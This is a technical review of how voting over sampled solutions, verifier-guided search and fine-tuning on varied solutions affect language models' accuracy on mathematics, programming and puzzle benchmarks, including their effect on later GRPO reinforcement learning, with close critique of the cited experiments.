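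*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the benefit of voting only when it helps, for two models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Compared with always taking five votes, this would give between 1.09 and 1.74 times the accuracy for less than a third of the computation, but knowing when voting helps requires the answer key. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proposes a different signal, which is whether the model reaches the same answer again when its solution is cut off partway and it writes a new ending.

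Strong models have less to gain from sampling many solutions to problems they already solve reliably. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, which took about 15 times the computation. The study was small, and a second model picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, but no method could have added more than two percentage points. Voting helps most on problems where the model's most common answer is right but many of its other answers are wrong.

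### When a different source helps more than another sample

Once a vote has settled on the model's most common answer, further samples from the same model and prompt add nothing. A different prompt, method or model might have a different most common answer, but adding it helps only if the sources fail on different problems. In a vote, the accuracy of the new source also matters.

Suppose three models each answer 70% of two-option questions correctly, and drawing more samples from any of them would not change its answers. If they fail independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, it is right only 70% of the time. Adding weaker models can lower accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate alone than in a majority vote with two models that are each right 60% of the time, because that vote is right only 79.2% of the time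 even if all three fail independently.

The errors of real models are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the team allowed for those similarities. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract models that have nothing in common. Whatever the cause, a vote fails when enough models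 choose the same wrong option.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answer, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, fifteen random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

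Varying the prompt takes fewer resources than adding models. On GSM8K, LaMDA-137B, an older Google model, scored 17.1% with one greedy solution. Wang and colleagues raised this to 18.6% by voting over three sets of worked examples in the prompt, and to 19.2% by voting over 40 different orders of the same examples. Voting over 40 random samples from one prompt gave 27.7%, so reordering examples is a poor source of useful variety. The comparison doesn't show whether asking for different methods would work better, because the altered prompts still contained similar examples and each produced only one greedy solution.

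*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) studies a method for models that process images and text. The method alters the input in several ways, draws short samples for each version, and favours answers that recur. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the method's effect to the format of the model's output rather than to the altered inputs. A fair test of such methods therefore has to compare them with an ordinary vote that uses the same output format.

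Other methods try to force variety while the model is writing. Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, work on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes internally at each token. Their method, SPREAD, writes N solutions in parallel and pauses at four points, after 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens. At each pause it takes the current activations h₁, …, h_N and finds a small adjustment vᵢ for each one. The adjustments

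maximise det(I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), subject to ‖vᵢ‖² ≤ αᵢ for every i

where the columns of H and V are the activations and the adjustments, I is the identity matrix, and αᵢ limits the size of each adjustment. The determinant grows as the adjusted activations point in more different directions. For two arrows of length 1 whose angle has cosine c, it equals 4 − c², which is 3 if they point the same way and 4 if they are at right angles. SPREAD keeps adding the same adjustments to later tokens until the next pause. Unlike the numbered strategies of Shah and colleagues, this needs no training.

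The gains were small and uneven. The team tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters, using the best temperature for each method. On MATH-500, SPREAD's pass@N was 57.6% against 55.8% for ordinary sampling with the general model, and 85.4% against 84.6% with a version specialised in mathematics. On the 30 problems of a competition called AIME, SPREAD solved one more problem with each model. All the runs used a single random seed, so differences of this size could be chance. By GPT-4.1-mini's count, SPREAD produced hardly any more distinct approaches on the two larger tests. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues acknowledge that different activations need not mean different reasoning, and these counts suggest that SPREAD mostly changed the activations without changing the reasoning.

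### Searching with a verifier

Voting will discard a correct solution that appears once in a thousand samples, but a good verifier can find it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem and distinguished coverage (pass@k) from precision, which is how often one can identify a correct sample.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept rising with more samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. For many models and tasks, coverage c after k samples roughly followed c = exp(akᵇ),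 with a and b fitted to the data. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in samples often added a similar amount of coverage.

Tests can check each attempt to fix a software fault, but most mathematics problems don't come with tests. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the final answer: voting, taking the sample with the highest score from a reward model (a network trained to rate responses), and weighting each vote by that score. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The researchers also read 105 solutions with correct answers to the easier GSM8K problems and found that over 90% used valid reasoning rather than luck, which a better verifier might detect.

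A verifier that occasionally accepts a wrong solution can ruin the search when right ones are rare. Suppose 5% of samples are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Among 2,000 samples, 100 are right and 1,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts 95 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong. With 20,000 samples it accepts 950 of each. In general, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

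pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of samples that are right, a is the verifier's acceptance rate for right solutions and f is its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The number of samples doesn't appear. (The formula in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) is the special case where the verifier judges right and wrong solutions equally well.) Cutting f from 5% to 1% raises the share from 50% to 83%.

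In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that an imperfect verifier limits the gains from repeated sampling in programming. They accepted programs that passed the limited tests of the HumanEval benchmark, then checked them with the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suite more often. For several models, even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the accepted programs were wrong.

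They also found that making more attempts can reduce the value of the search. Easy problems usually yield an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, five attempts or fewer was best for all four models in that comparison, even ignoring the computation used. A verifier that wrongly rejects good solutions does less damage, because one can usually draw more samples. But such rejections are common. Brown and colleagues found that the test cases for 35 of 122 competition problems rejected some of the solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

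*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This finding and that of Stroebl and colleagues can both be true. Suppose a stronger model is right 60% of the time, but the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong solutions instead of 5%. By the formula, 93% of the accepted solutions are still right, compared with 50% for the weaker model. Because the verifier's error rate can depend on the model, it needs measuring again whenever the model changes.

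Adding more verifiers has the same problem as adding more voters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that extra language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to get through if the judges miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

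Combining a verifier with a vote can partly avoid the ceiling. In the example above, the 95 right solutions all give the same answer, so they will win a vote among the accepted solutions unless most of the 95 wrong ones also agree with each other. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that when the highest-scoring solution was chosen, accuracy soon stopped rising with more samples and sometimes fell. Methods that combined the verifier's scores with the vote stayed 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points above plain voting, from 2 samples to 128. With four samples, they raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems from 66.8% to 79.7%.

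### Tests with altered or adversarial problems

Nearly all of these results measure accuracy on standard benchmarks. Accuracy can rise on every benchmark without the model becoming any less sensitive to change, so these results don't show whether sampling makes a model more robust, and few experiments test this directly.

In the paper that introduced self-consistency, Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the prompt's worked examples with random ones, leaving only the final answers correct. LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9% with a single solution, and from 27.7% to 23.4% with voting. Voting with the flawed prompt was still more accurate than a single solution with the original prompt. But voting did not make the model less sensitive to the flaw, which reduced the number of correct answers by about 13% without voting and 16% with it.

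Voting also helped PaLM-540B solve problems longer than any in the prompt. The examples in the prompt showed how to join the last letters of two words or track two coin flips, while the test problems had four words or four flips. Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 65.8% to 70.8% on the letter task and from 88.2% to 91.2% on the coin task. LaMDA's accuracy on the letter task was 8.2% with or without voting.

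The third test used ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models, each asking whether one sentence follows from another. Voting improved PaLM's accuracy by 9.7, 5.6 and 2.8 points on ANLI's three rounds. It improved accuracy by 7.4 and 7.2 points on two ordinary tests of the same skill, so voting had no particular advantage on the adversarial questions.

A more recent test gave much worse results. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models check the individual steps of mathematical solutions, including altered versions designed to test robustness. Voting cut the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 76.3% to 32.0% on one question about the altered versions and from 54.1% to 31.1% on another. The paper attributes this to the model consistently applying a wrong rule, which voting reinforces.

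That could account for the second fall but not fully for the first, if the scores are accuracies. A vote can be wrong only when at most half of the attempts are right. If the vote is right on a share V of the items, single attempts can be right at most V + (1 − V)/2 of the time. A single-attempt accuracy of 76.3% therefore implies a vote accuracy of at least 52.6%. Something else probably differed between the two conditions, such as the temperature or how the software read the answers. Voting did help after fine-tuning. The best score for locating errors in the altered versions, 81.7%, came from a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with voting.

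*MATH-Perturb* (2025) comes closer to testing whether sampling makes a model more robust. It makes hard alterations to competition problems and measures pass@k and voting on them, with up to 64 solutions per problem, but for only three models. If sampling does make a model more robust, the drop in score from the original problems to the altered ones should shrink as the number of samples grows. Showing that using different methods caused this would also require sorting the solutions by method.

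## Does fine-tuning on several solutions per problem help?

Varied solutions can also be used to train the model, whereas sampling and voting leave it unchanged. In most experiments, this training raises the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds (pass@k). The effect on a single attempt (pass@1) is smaller, and for some models it is negative.

### How the procedure works

First, the model being trained or a stronger teacher writes many solutions to each training problem. A verifier then discards solutions with a wrong final answer, or programs that fail their tests, and software removes near-duplicates from the rest. Finally, supervised fine-tuning uses each remaining solution as a separate example.

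Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to the coin problem and 80 reach the right answer, 15. Of these, 72 count cases and 8 subtract. Training on all 80 would teach the model to count cases nine times out of ten, which it does already. Keeping one solution of each kind would give the two methods equal weight. A verifier that checks the final answer can still accept bad reasoning, such as a solution that multiplies the 4 tosses by 4 and subtracts 1 to get 15.

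Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of this procedure in *STaR*. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the method keeps the reasoning that leads to the right answer. When the model fails, it gets the right answer as a hint and tries again. The model then trains on all the reasoning that reached the right answer, and the cycle repeats. The purpose was to obtain worked reasoning without paying people to write it, not to increase variety.

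*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, proposed rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones and uses their equations to remove duplicates. Two differently worded solutions that both calculate 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 would count as duplicates. Accuracy improved more when the added data contained more distinct solutions. With solutions pooled from several models, LLaMA-7B scored 49.3% on GSM8K, compared with 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a set with more distinct solutions also has more examples, so part of the gain could come from the extra data.

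### Adding solutions to the same problems

The same difficulty affects a larger programming experiment by Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They started with 70,000 problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on one, two or five solutions to each. Several teacher models wrote the extra solutions at various temperatures. Average pass@1 across six benchmarks and three training runs was higher with two or five solutions than with one.

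This result is useful to someone who has run out of problems, because more solutions are usually easier to get than more problems. But it is weak evidence that variety itself helps, because the larger sets also had more examples and drew on more teachers. The team did not compare them with equally large sets that added new problems or rewordings of the first solution instead. They also did not report pass@k for larger k, where variety should help most.

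The solutions in this experiment also passed only about half of their tests on average, so many may have been wrong. The exact number is hard to know because the tests were also flawed. Gureja and colleagues asked programmers to review the tests a language model had written for 300 Python solutions, and only 21% of the tests were both correct and complete. Of the solutions that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts.

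A strict verifier can therefore remove some of the variety that the procedure is meant to add. When the team required solutions to pass more than two tests, the remaining examples came from easier problems and the trained model got worse. With the same number of training examples, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring 100%. This depended on good tests, since a lower threshold with simple tests slightly reduced accuracy on a difficult benchmark.

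Correctness still mattered. In another experiment, the team trained on two sets of about 41,000 solutions to the same problems. Solutions in one set passed 85% of their tests on average, and those in the other passed 5%. Training on the first set gave a pass@1 about three points higher.

### Fewer problems with more solutions each

Ju and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on either 300 problems with one solution each or 100 problems with three solutions each, so both datasets had 300 examples. They tested it on AIME 2024, on the hardest level of MATH-500, and on a set of olympiad problems.

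They used Reasoning Path Divergence, which compares summaries of each solution's steps, to choose the 100 problems and their solutions. For each problem, they calculated each solution's average distance from the others, then ranked the problems by their largest average. A problem could therefore rank highly even if nine of its solutions counted cases and only one used subtraction. From each of the top 100 problems, they took three solutions that were far apart.

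Fine-tuning on several solutions per problem, rather than one, raised pass@16 by 2.8 points on average. The largest gain was on AIME, from 30.8% to 35.8%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is six more successes over four runs. Pass@1 was unchanged on AIME, 3.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 0.5 points lower on the olympiad problems.

However, the one-solution set used randomly chosen problems, so the two sets differed in their problems as well as in the number of solutions. A third set, of 100 random problems with three random solutions each, gives a fairer comparison. The table shows averages over the three tests and includes a second model.

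| Training set | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@16 | Qwen2.5-3B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-3B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 35.3% | 58.3% | 17.5% | 46.0% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 32.8% | 59.3% | 20.2% | 47.4% |
| 100 selected problems, three selected solutions each | 36.2% | 61.1% | 18.8% | 48.9% |

Replacing new problems with extra random solutions raised pass@16 by only 1.0 and 1.4 points for the two models. It lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points for one model and raised it by 2.8 for the other. Selecting the solutions instead of choosing them at random added another 1.5 to 1.8 points at pass@16.

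Ju and colleagues also tested the two parts of the selection separately, using Qwen3-4B on the MATH-500 problems. Compared with random choice, selecting only the solutions raised pass@16 by 0.2 points, selecting only the problems raised it by 1.1, and doing both raised it by 2.1. At pass@1, selecting solutions helped more than selecting problems, with gains of 1.9 and 0.7 points. Selecting solutions may have done so little for pass@16 partly because most of the available problems had no second strategy to find, according to the team's own check.

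The team left out an important comparison by not training on 300 problems chosen for their varied solutions but with only one solution each. Problems that allow several approaches might be better training problems, in which case this set would also do well.

The best number of solutions is also uncertain. With 300 examples in total, pass@16 on MATH-500 was 77.4% with one solution per problem, 78.0% with two, 79.3% with three, 79.1% with four and 78.5% with five. The team describes three as the peak, but its lead over four equals one extra success across four runs of a 134-problem test. Pass@1 was highest with five solutions, at 53.9%. Training on all 16 solutions to each of 225 problems, for the same number of steps, did worse, with 47.2% at pass@1 and 77.8% at pass@16.

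The advantage at pass@16 also appeared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging 1.9 points. When the team added programming problems to the training data, pass@16 on HumanEval rose from 80.7% to 87.2%. With ten times as many examples, the average gain on the mathematics tests was 2.6 points, close to the original 2.8. But the team's filtered pool held only about 1,600 problems. Unless the team enlarged it, the 3,000 single-solution problems in this larger comparison must have included some from outside the pool, and part of the gain could come from filtering.

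The gain also persisted after reinforcement learning. Ju and colleagues used GRPO to train both versions of Qwen3-4B further on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. The model that began with three selected solutions per problem still led by 2.9 points at pass@16, and its average lead at pass@1 grew from 0.9 points to 2.6. This suggests that reinforcement learning can use broader coverage to improve single attempts. However, they did not apply reinforcement learning to the model trained on the random three-solution set, so it's unclear whether the lead came from the problems or the solutions.

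### When fifty examples are enough

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, used a much smaller set of solutions and found that the number per problem made almost no difference. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 50 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long, exploratory reasoning. The training set had one solution each for 50 problems, two each for 25 problems or five each for 10 problems. They tested each trained model on 256 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

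Pass@1 was 19.3% with 50 problems, 20.9% with 25 and 21.2% with 10. A majority vote over the 64 attempts scored 33.6%, 33.6% and 33.2%, so the 10-problem setup got one fewer problem right than the other two. Solution length mattered more. With 50 problems and one solution each, increasing the average length from about 2,400 to 7,900 tokens raised the majority vote's accuracy from 27.0% to 37.1%.

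Du and colleagues think that fine-tuning on fifty examples prompts the model to explore, check and revise, which it can already do. So few examples are unlikely to teach it much mathematics. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, with the model scoring 21.2% at pass@1, which supports their view. If the training mainly teaches a way of working, ten problems may demonstrate it as well as fifty.

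Variety in style may even hurt performance with so few examples. Fine-tuning on fifty long solutions by human volunteers gave a pass@1 of only 3.9% to 5.5%, depending on the version. Du and colleagues suspect that differences in style between the volunteers were one cause. They did not test this, for example by training on only one volunteer's solutions, and human solutions differ from a model's in many other ways.

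### Holding the problems and the amount of data fixed

Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of variety. They had several strong models write at least ten correct solutions to each problem. They built two training sets from these, one with the most varied solutions to each problem and one with the least varied, and fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each set. The tasks were mathematics, programming and finding a path through a grid with blocked squares.

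On average, the varied set raised pass@10 by 6.2 points and pass@1 by 0.65. The averages below cover the four models.

| Task | Gain at pass@1 | Gain at pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | −0.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Mathematics | 1.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Programming | 0.8 points | 2.8 points |

The varied set scored higher in 8 of the 12 comparisons at pass@1. If each comparison were a coin toss, it would do at least that well about 19% of the time, so this result could easily be chance. At pass@10 it scored higher in 10, lower in one and the same in one. Leaving out the tie, coin tosses would produce a result at least that good only about 0.6% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the models share training data, but the evidence for a gain is clearly much stronger at pass@10. The programming results were the weakest. Of the four models tested at pass@10,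 one did worse with the varied set, one did the same and one gained one point. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small training set.

Raising the temperature at test time achieved much of the same gain. At their default temperatures, the two smallest models had an average pass@10 over the three tasks of 44.7% after training on the less varied set and 51.2% after training on the varied set. Raising the temperature to 1.2 after training on the less varied set increased average pass@10 to 50.2% but lowered average pass@1 from 28.9% to 26.3%. Training on the varied set gave an average pass@1 of 29.7%, so unlike a higher temperature, it raised pass@10 without making single attempts worse. Ju and colleagues used one temperature throughout, so a higher one might have closed some of their gap as well.

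The kind of variety that produced the gain is less clear. Li and colleagues used edit distance for the grid paths and embedding distance for the other tasks, and both can be affected by wording. Since several teachers wrote the solutions, the most varied set may also have mixed the teachers' styles more than the other set did. In the grid task, the solution is just the list of moves, so a large edit distance means a different path. The 8.5-point gain there is therefore the best evidence that different solutions, and not just different wording, improve coverage.

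Both groups then went through ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The team reports that the models that had started with varied solutions still led by about 4 points at pass@10 and 1 point at pass@1. In programming, however, three of the four models had a lower pass@1 than their counterparts. These results agree with Ju and colleagues' result on coverage, but give less support to the idea that single attempts improve too.

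### Keeping the solutions apart

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't indicate which of several solutions the model should write. For the coin problem, one training example gives the case count and another gives the subtraction, so the model has to divide its probability between them. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) adds a set of control tokens that steer the whole solution. Like the numbered strategies of Shah and colleagues, these tokens let a user ask for different attempts by changing the start of the text.

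During training, an algorithm matches the tokens one-to-one with the available solutions to find the pairing that the model already predicts best, so nobody has to decide in advance which token stands for which method. Suppose the model's prediction error with token A is 1.0 for the subtraction and 1.4 for the case count, and with token B it is 1.1 and 1.2. The algorithm gives A the subtraction and B the case count, because the total error is then 2.2 rather than 2.5, and training strengthens that pairing. Without the one-to-one rule, both tokens would be matched to the subtraction, since the model predicts it better with either token.

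According to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning merges modes of reasoning that this training keeps separate. After reinforcement learning, the models did better than ordinarily fine-tuned ones on mathematics, both at pass@1 and in votes, and on programming at pass@1. However, the solutions came from several teacher models, so a token might represent a teacher's style instead of a method. Testing the approach with several solutions from one teacher would help show which it represents.

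Varied solutions can also be used in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses to the same problem. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of producing such pairs. Its own method, Diversified-ThinkSolve, first proposes different approaches and then uses them to solve the problem. The best results were gains of 7.1% on GSM8K and 4.2% on the MATH benchmark over the original model. The method took about 3% more computation than the baseline, while a tree search took nearly five times as much as the baseline and gained less. These gains overstate the contribution of variety because they include whatever any preference training would have added.

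### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Ju and colleagues found their most consistent gains at pass@16, and Li and colleagues found theirs at pass@10. Du and colleagues reported only pass@1 and voting accuracy, which can stay the same even when the model solves more problems in at least one sample. They had enough samples to calculate pass@64, which would show whether their result conflicts with the others.

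The amount of data is another possible explanation, and two teams tested it within their own set-ups. Ju and colleagues measured almost the same gain with 300 examples as with 3,000. On the grid task, Li and colleagues found that the gap between the varied and less varied sets widened when they increased the data from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Neither team tested as few as 50 examples, so the idea that the benefit requires a minimum amount of data is still a guess.

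The model clearly affects pass@1, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B gave opposite results. Size alone doesn't explain the differences in coverage. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Llama model gained more at pass@10 than the larger one, but among the Qwen models the larger one did. Du and colleagues used a much larger model because 50 examples did not produce the new way of working in versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They did not vary the number of solutions per problem on those smaller versions.

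Ju and colleagues compared their measure of diversity with others by using each to choose the 100 problems and three solutions to each. On MATH-500, pass@16 was 79.3% with Reasoning Path Divergence, 77.8% with embeddings of the full text and 77.2% with random choice. On AIME, full-text embeddings did no better than random choice. This seems to conflict with the large gains that Li and colleagues obtained in mathematics using embeddings, but they compared the most varied solutions with the least varied ones, which is a wider contrast than varied against random. They had also confirmed that the solutions were correct.

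Even the best measure changed the model's behaviour only slightly. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-4B solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts after training on several solutions per problem, its correct solutions were about 4% further apart by Reasoning Path Divergence than those of the model trained on one solution per problem. On problems it nearly always solved, they were about 5% closer together. The extra successes may therefore have come from something other than a wider range of methods, but nobody in these studies sorted the trained model's solutions by method to check.

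Verifier error is the least tested explanation. Incorrect solutions did no harm in the 50-example study but lowered scores by about three points in the programming study, where the failing programs passed almost none of their tests. The first result may hold only when the examples teach a way of working, or when most of the steps in a wrong solution are sound. Ju and colleagues had no answer key and checked only that each solution ended with a clear final answer, so their varied sets could contain more wrong solutions than their random ones. Selecting unusual solutions also tends to select mistakes, since a wrong solution often differs from all the correct ones. None of these experiments varied the number of solutions and the share of wrong ones separately, which would be necessary to measure this effect.

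## Do diverse solutions before reinforcement learning improve generalisation after it?

Fine-tuning is often only a step before reinforcement learning, and a high score after fine-tuning doesn't reliably show that the model is well prepared. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports cases where fine-tuning improved a model's score, yet after reinforcement learning the model was substantially worse than one that had skipped fine-tuning. Pass@k at large k predicted the final result better. Since varied solutions mainly raise pass@k, they might prepare a model well for reinforcement learning even when they barely improve pass@1.

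Two studies from 2026 tested this. Zhang and colleagues selected varied or similar solutions from large pools, while RRV and colleagues prompted a model to solve each problem in many ways. In both, varied solutions usually led to better results after reinforcement learning, but how much they helped depended heavily on the comparison.

### How a group of attempts produces a learning signal

In GRPO, the algorithm in both studies, the model makes G attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each incorrect attempt has an advantage of about −0.58. The advantage sets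 the direction and strength of the update to that attempt's tokens.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average. All the advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

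| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Model A from the discussion of pass@k solves each of two problems half the time, so 99.2% of its groups are mixed. Model B always solves one problem and never the other, so none of its groups are. Reinforcement learning on these problems could therefore improve A but not B.

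Like pass@k, this chance depends only on p, so using several methods helps only if it changes how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model's usual method never works on a certain problem. If varied training leads it to solve the problem by another method in one attempt out of ten, p rises from 0 to 10%, and the chance of a mixed group rises from 0 to 57%. Zhang and colleagues propose that varied solutions help reinforcement learning in this way.

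### One teacher or twelve

Within each comparison, Zhang and colleagues changed only the solutions used for fine-tuning. Both copies of the model had the same starting weights, pool of problems, number of training solutions and reinforcement learning procedure. The researchers gave both copies the same test after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

The team first varied the number of teacher models that wrote the solutions, as a rough proxy for route diversity. The training problems came from RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers. Each generator, called an environment, produces one kind of puzzle at adjustable difficulty. The team then used a different puzzle collection, Enigmata, for reinforcement learning and testing.

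For Qwen3-4B-Base, using twelve teachers instead of one raised pass@64 by about 18 points. Increasing the number of environments from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when there were twelve teachers. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B trained on twelve solutions to each problem. Its pass@64 after reinforcement learning was 35.2% when twelve teachers had written the solutions and 28.0% when one teacher had written all twelve. Without any fine-tuning, it was 12.8%.

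The larger model also benefited from more teachers when reinforcement learning used mathematics problems instead of puzzles. After fine-tuning on puzzles from 16 environments, its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 34.1% with one teacher to 65.1% with twelve, but its pass@64 rose only from 81% to 83%. Most of the benefit on this test therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

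The number of teachers is a poor measure of variety, because adding teachers also changes which models write the solutions. In all these comparisons, the single teacher was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain could come from replacing its solutions with ones that suit the student better. Twelve teachers also beat a larger single teacher, Qwen3-14B, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. More teachers did not always help, however. In one series of mathematics tests, models with two teachers had an average pass@1 of 30.4%, compared with 21.5% for those with five.

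*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* likewise finds that a carefully mixed fine-tuning set works much better than solutions from a single larger model. Mixing sources can change the quality of the solutions as well as their variety, so either could explain this result too.

### Varied and similar selections from one pool

For a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues used their route fingerprint, which records the type and order of a solution's reasoning steps, to choose two sets of equal size from the same pool of correct solutions. To build the diverse set, a program grouped solutions with similar fingerprints and gave each group places in the set in proportion to its size. Within each group, it repeatedly added the solution farthest from those already chosen. The similar set contained the solutions closest to the pool's average fingerprint.

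The main experiment used OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each set had 50,000 solutions to puzzles from 64 RLVE environments. The test had 5,682 questions from 384 environments, of which 321 had not appeared in fine-tuning. On those 321, the model trained on the diverse set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8.

With eight attempts at every question, the diverse model solved all but 53 of the questions that the similar model solved (95.67%), plus 1,133 that the similar model missed. These figures imply totals of about 2,300 questions for the diverse model and 1,220 for the similar model, so the diverse selection almost doubled the number of questions solved.

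Each model had only one training run, so the size of the gap could change with another random seed. The 321 environments were left out of fine-tuning, but the later reinforcement learning covered all 384. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of solutions affected how well the models handled these puzzles after reinforcement learning on them, but it does not test puzzles that neither stage of training included.

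The similar set was also deliberately narrow, and few developers would choose their data that way. The program selected solutions from the whole pool instead of problem by problem, so the two sets could contain different problems. In a related pair of 50,000-solution sets, 5,910 problems had at least two solutions in the diverse set, compared with 10,482 in the similar set. Some of the benefit could therefore come from problem diversity.

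Results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, suggest that covering more kinds of puzzle is not the only reason diverse solutions can improve generalisation. The diverse and similar training sets both came from one pool of checked Sokoban solutions. After reinforcement learning, OLMo3-7B solved 53.6% of new boards within 64 attempts if it had first trained on the diverse set and 31.4% if it had first trained on the similar one. However, the fingerprints recorded movement around the board, so the diverse set may have contained more varied boards as well as more varied ways of solving them.

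In another experiment, a single teacher, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, wrote all the solutions, so mixing several teachers' styles can't explain the result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on diverse or similar selections of 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 solutions. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on diverse selections had a higher average pass@8 over ten mathematics competitions at all three selection sizes, by 3.39 to 6.17 points. Li and colleagues found a similar gain after reinforcement learning, of 4 points at pass@10.

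Zhang and colleagues also checked whether training on diverse solutions produced more mixed groups, with both correct and incorrect attempts, before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo3-7B on 100,000 diverse solutions from another collection and a second copy on 100,000 similar ones, then made eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems. The model trained on diverse solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on similar ones, although its average accuracy was slightly lower. The model without this fine-tuning had mixed results on 51.6%.

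These percentages correspond to 35, 30 and 33 problems, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change the comparison. The number of mixed groups can also rise because a model starts to fail sometimes on problems it used to solve every time. The OLMo3-7B models from the main puzzle experiment support the explanation better because, before reinforcement learning, the diverse model had both more mixed groups and fewer problems where every attempt failed.

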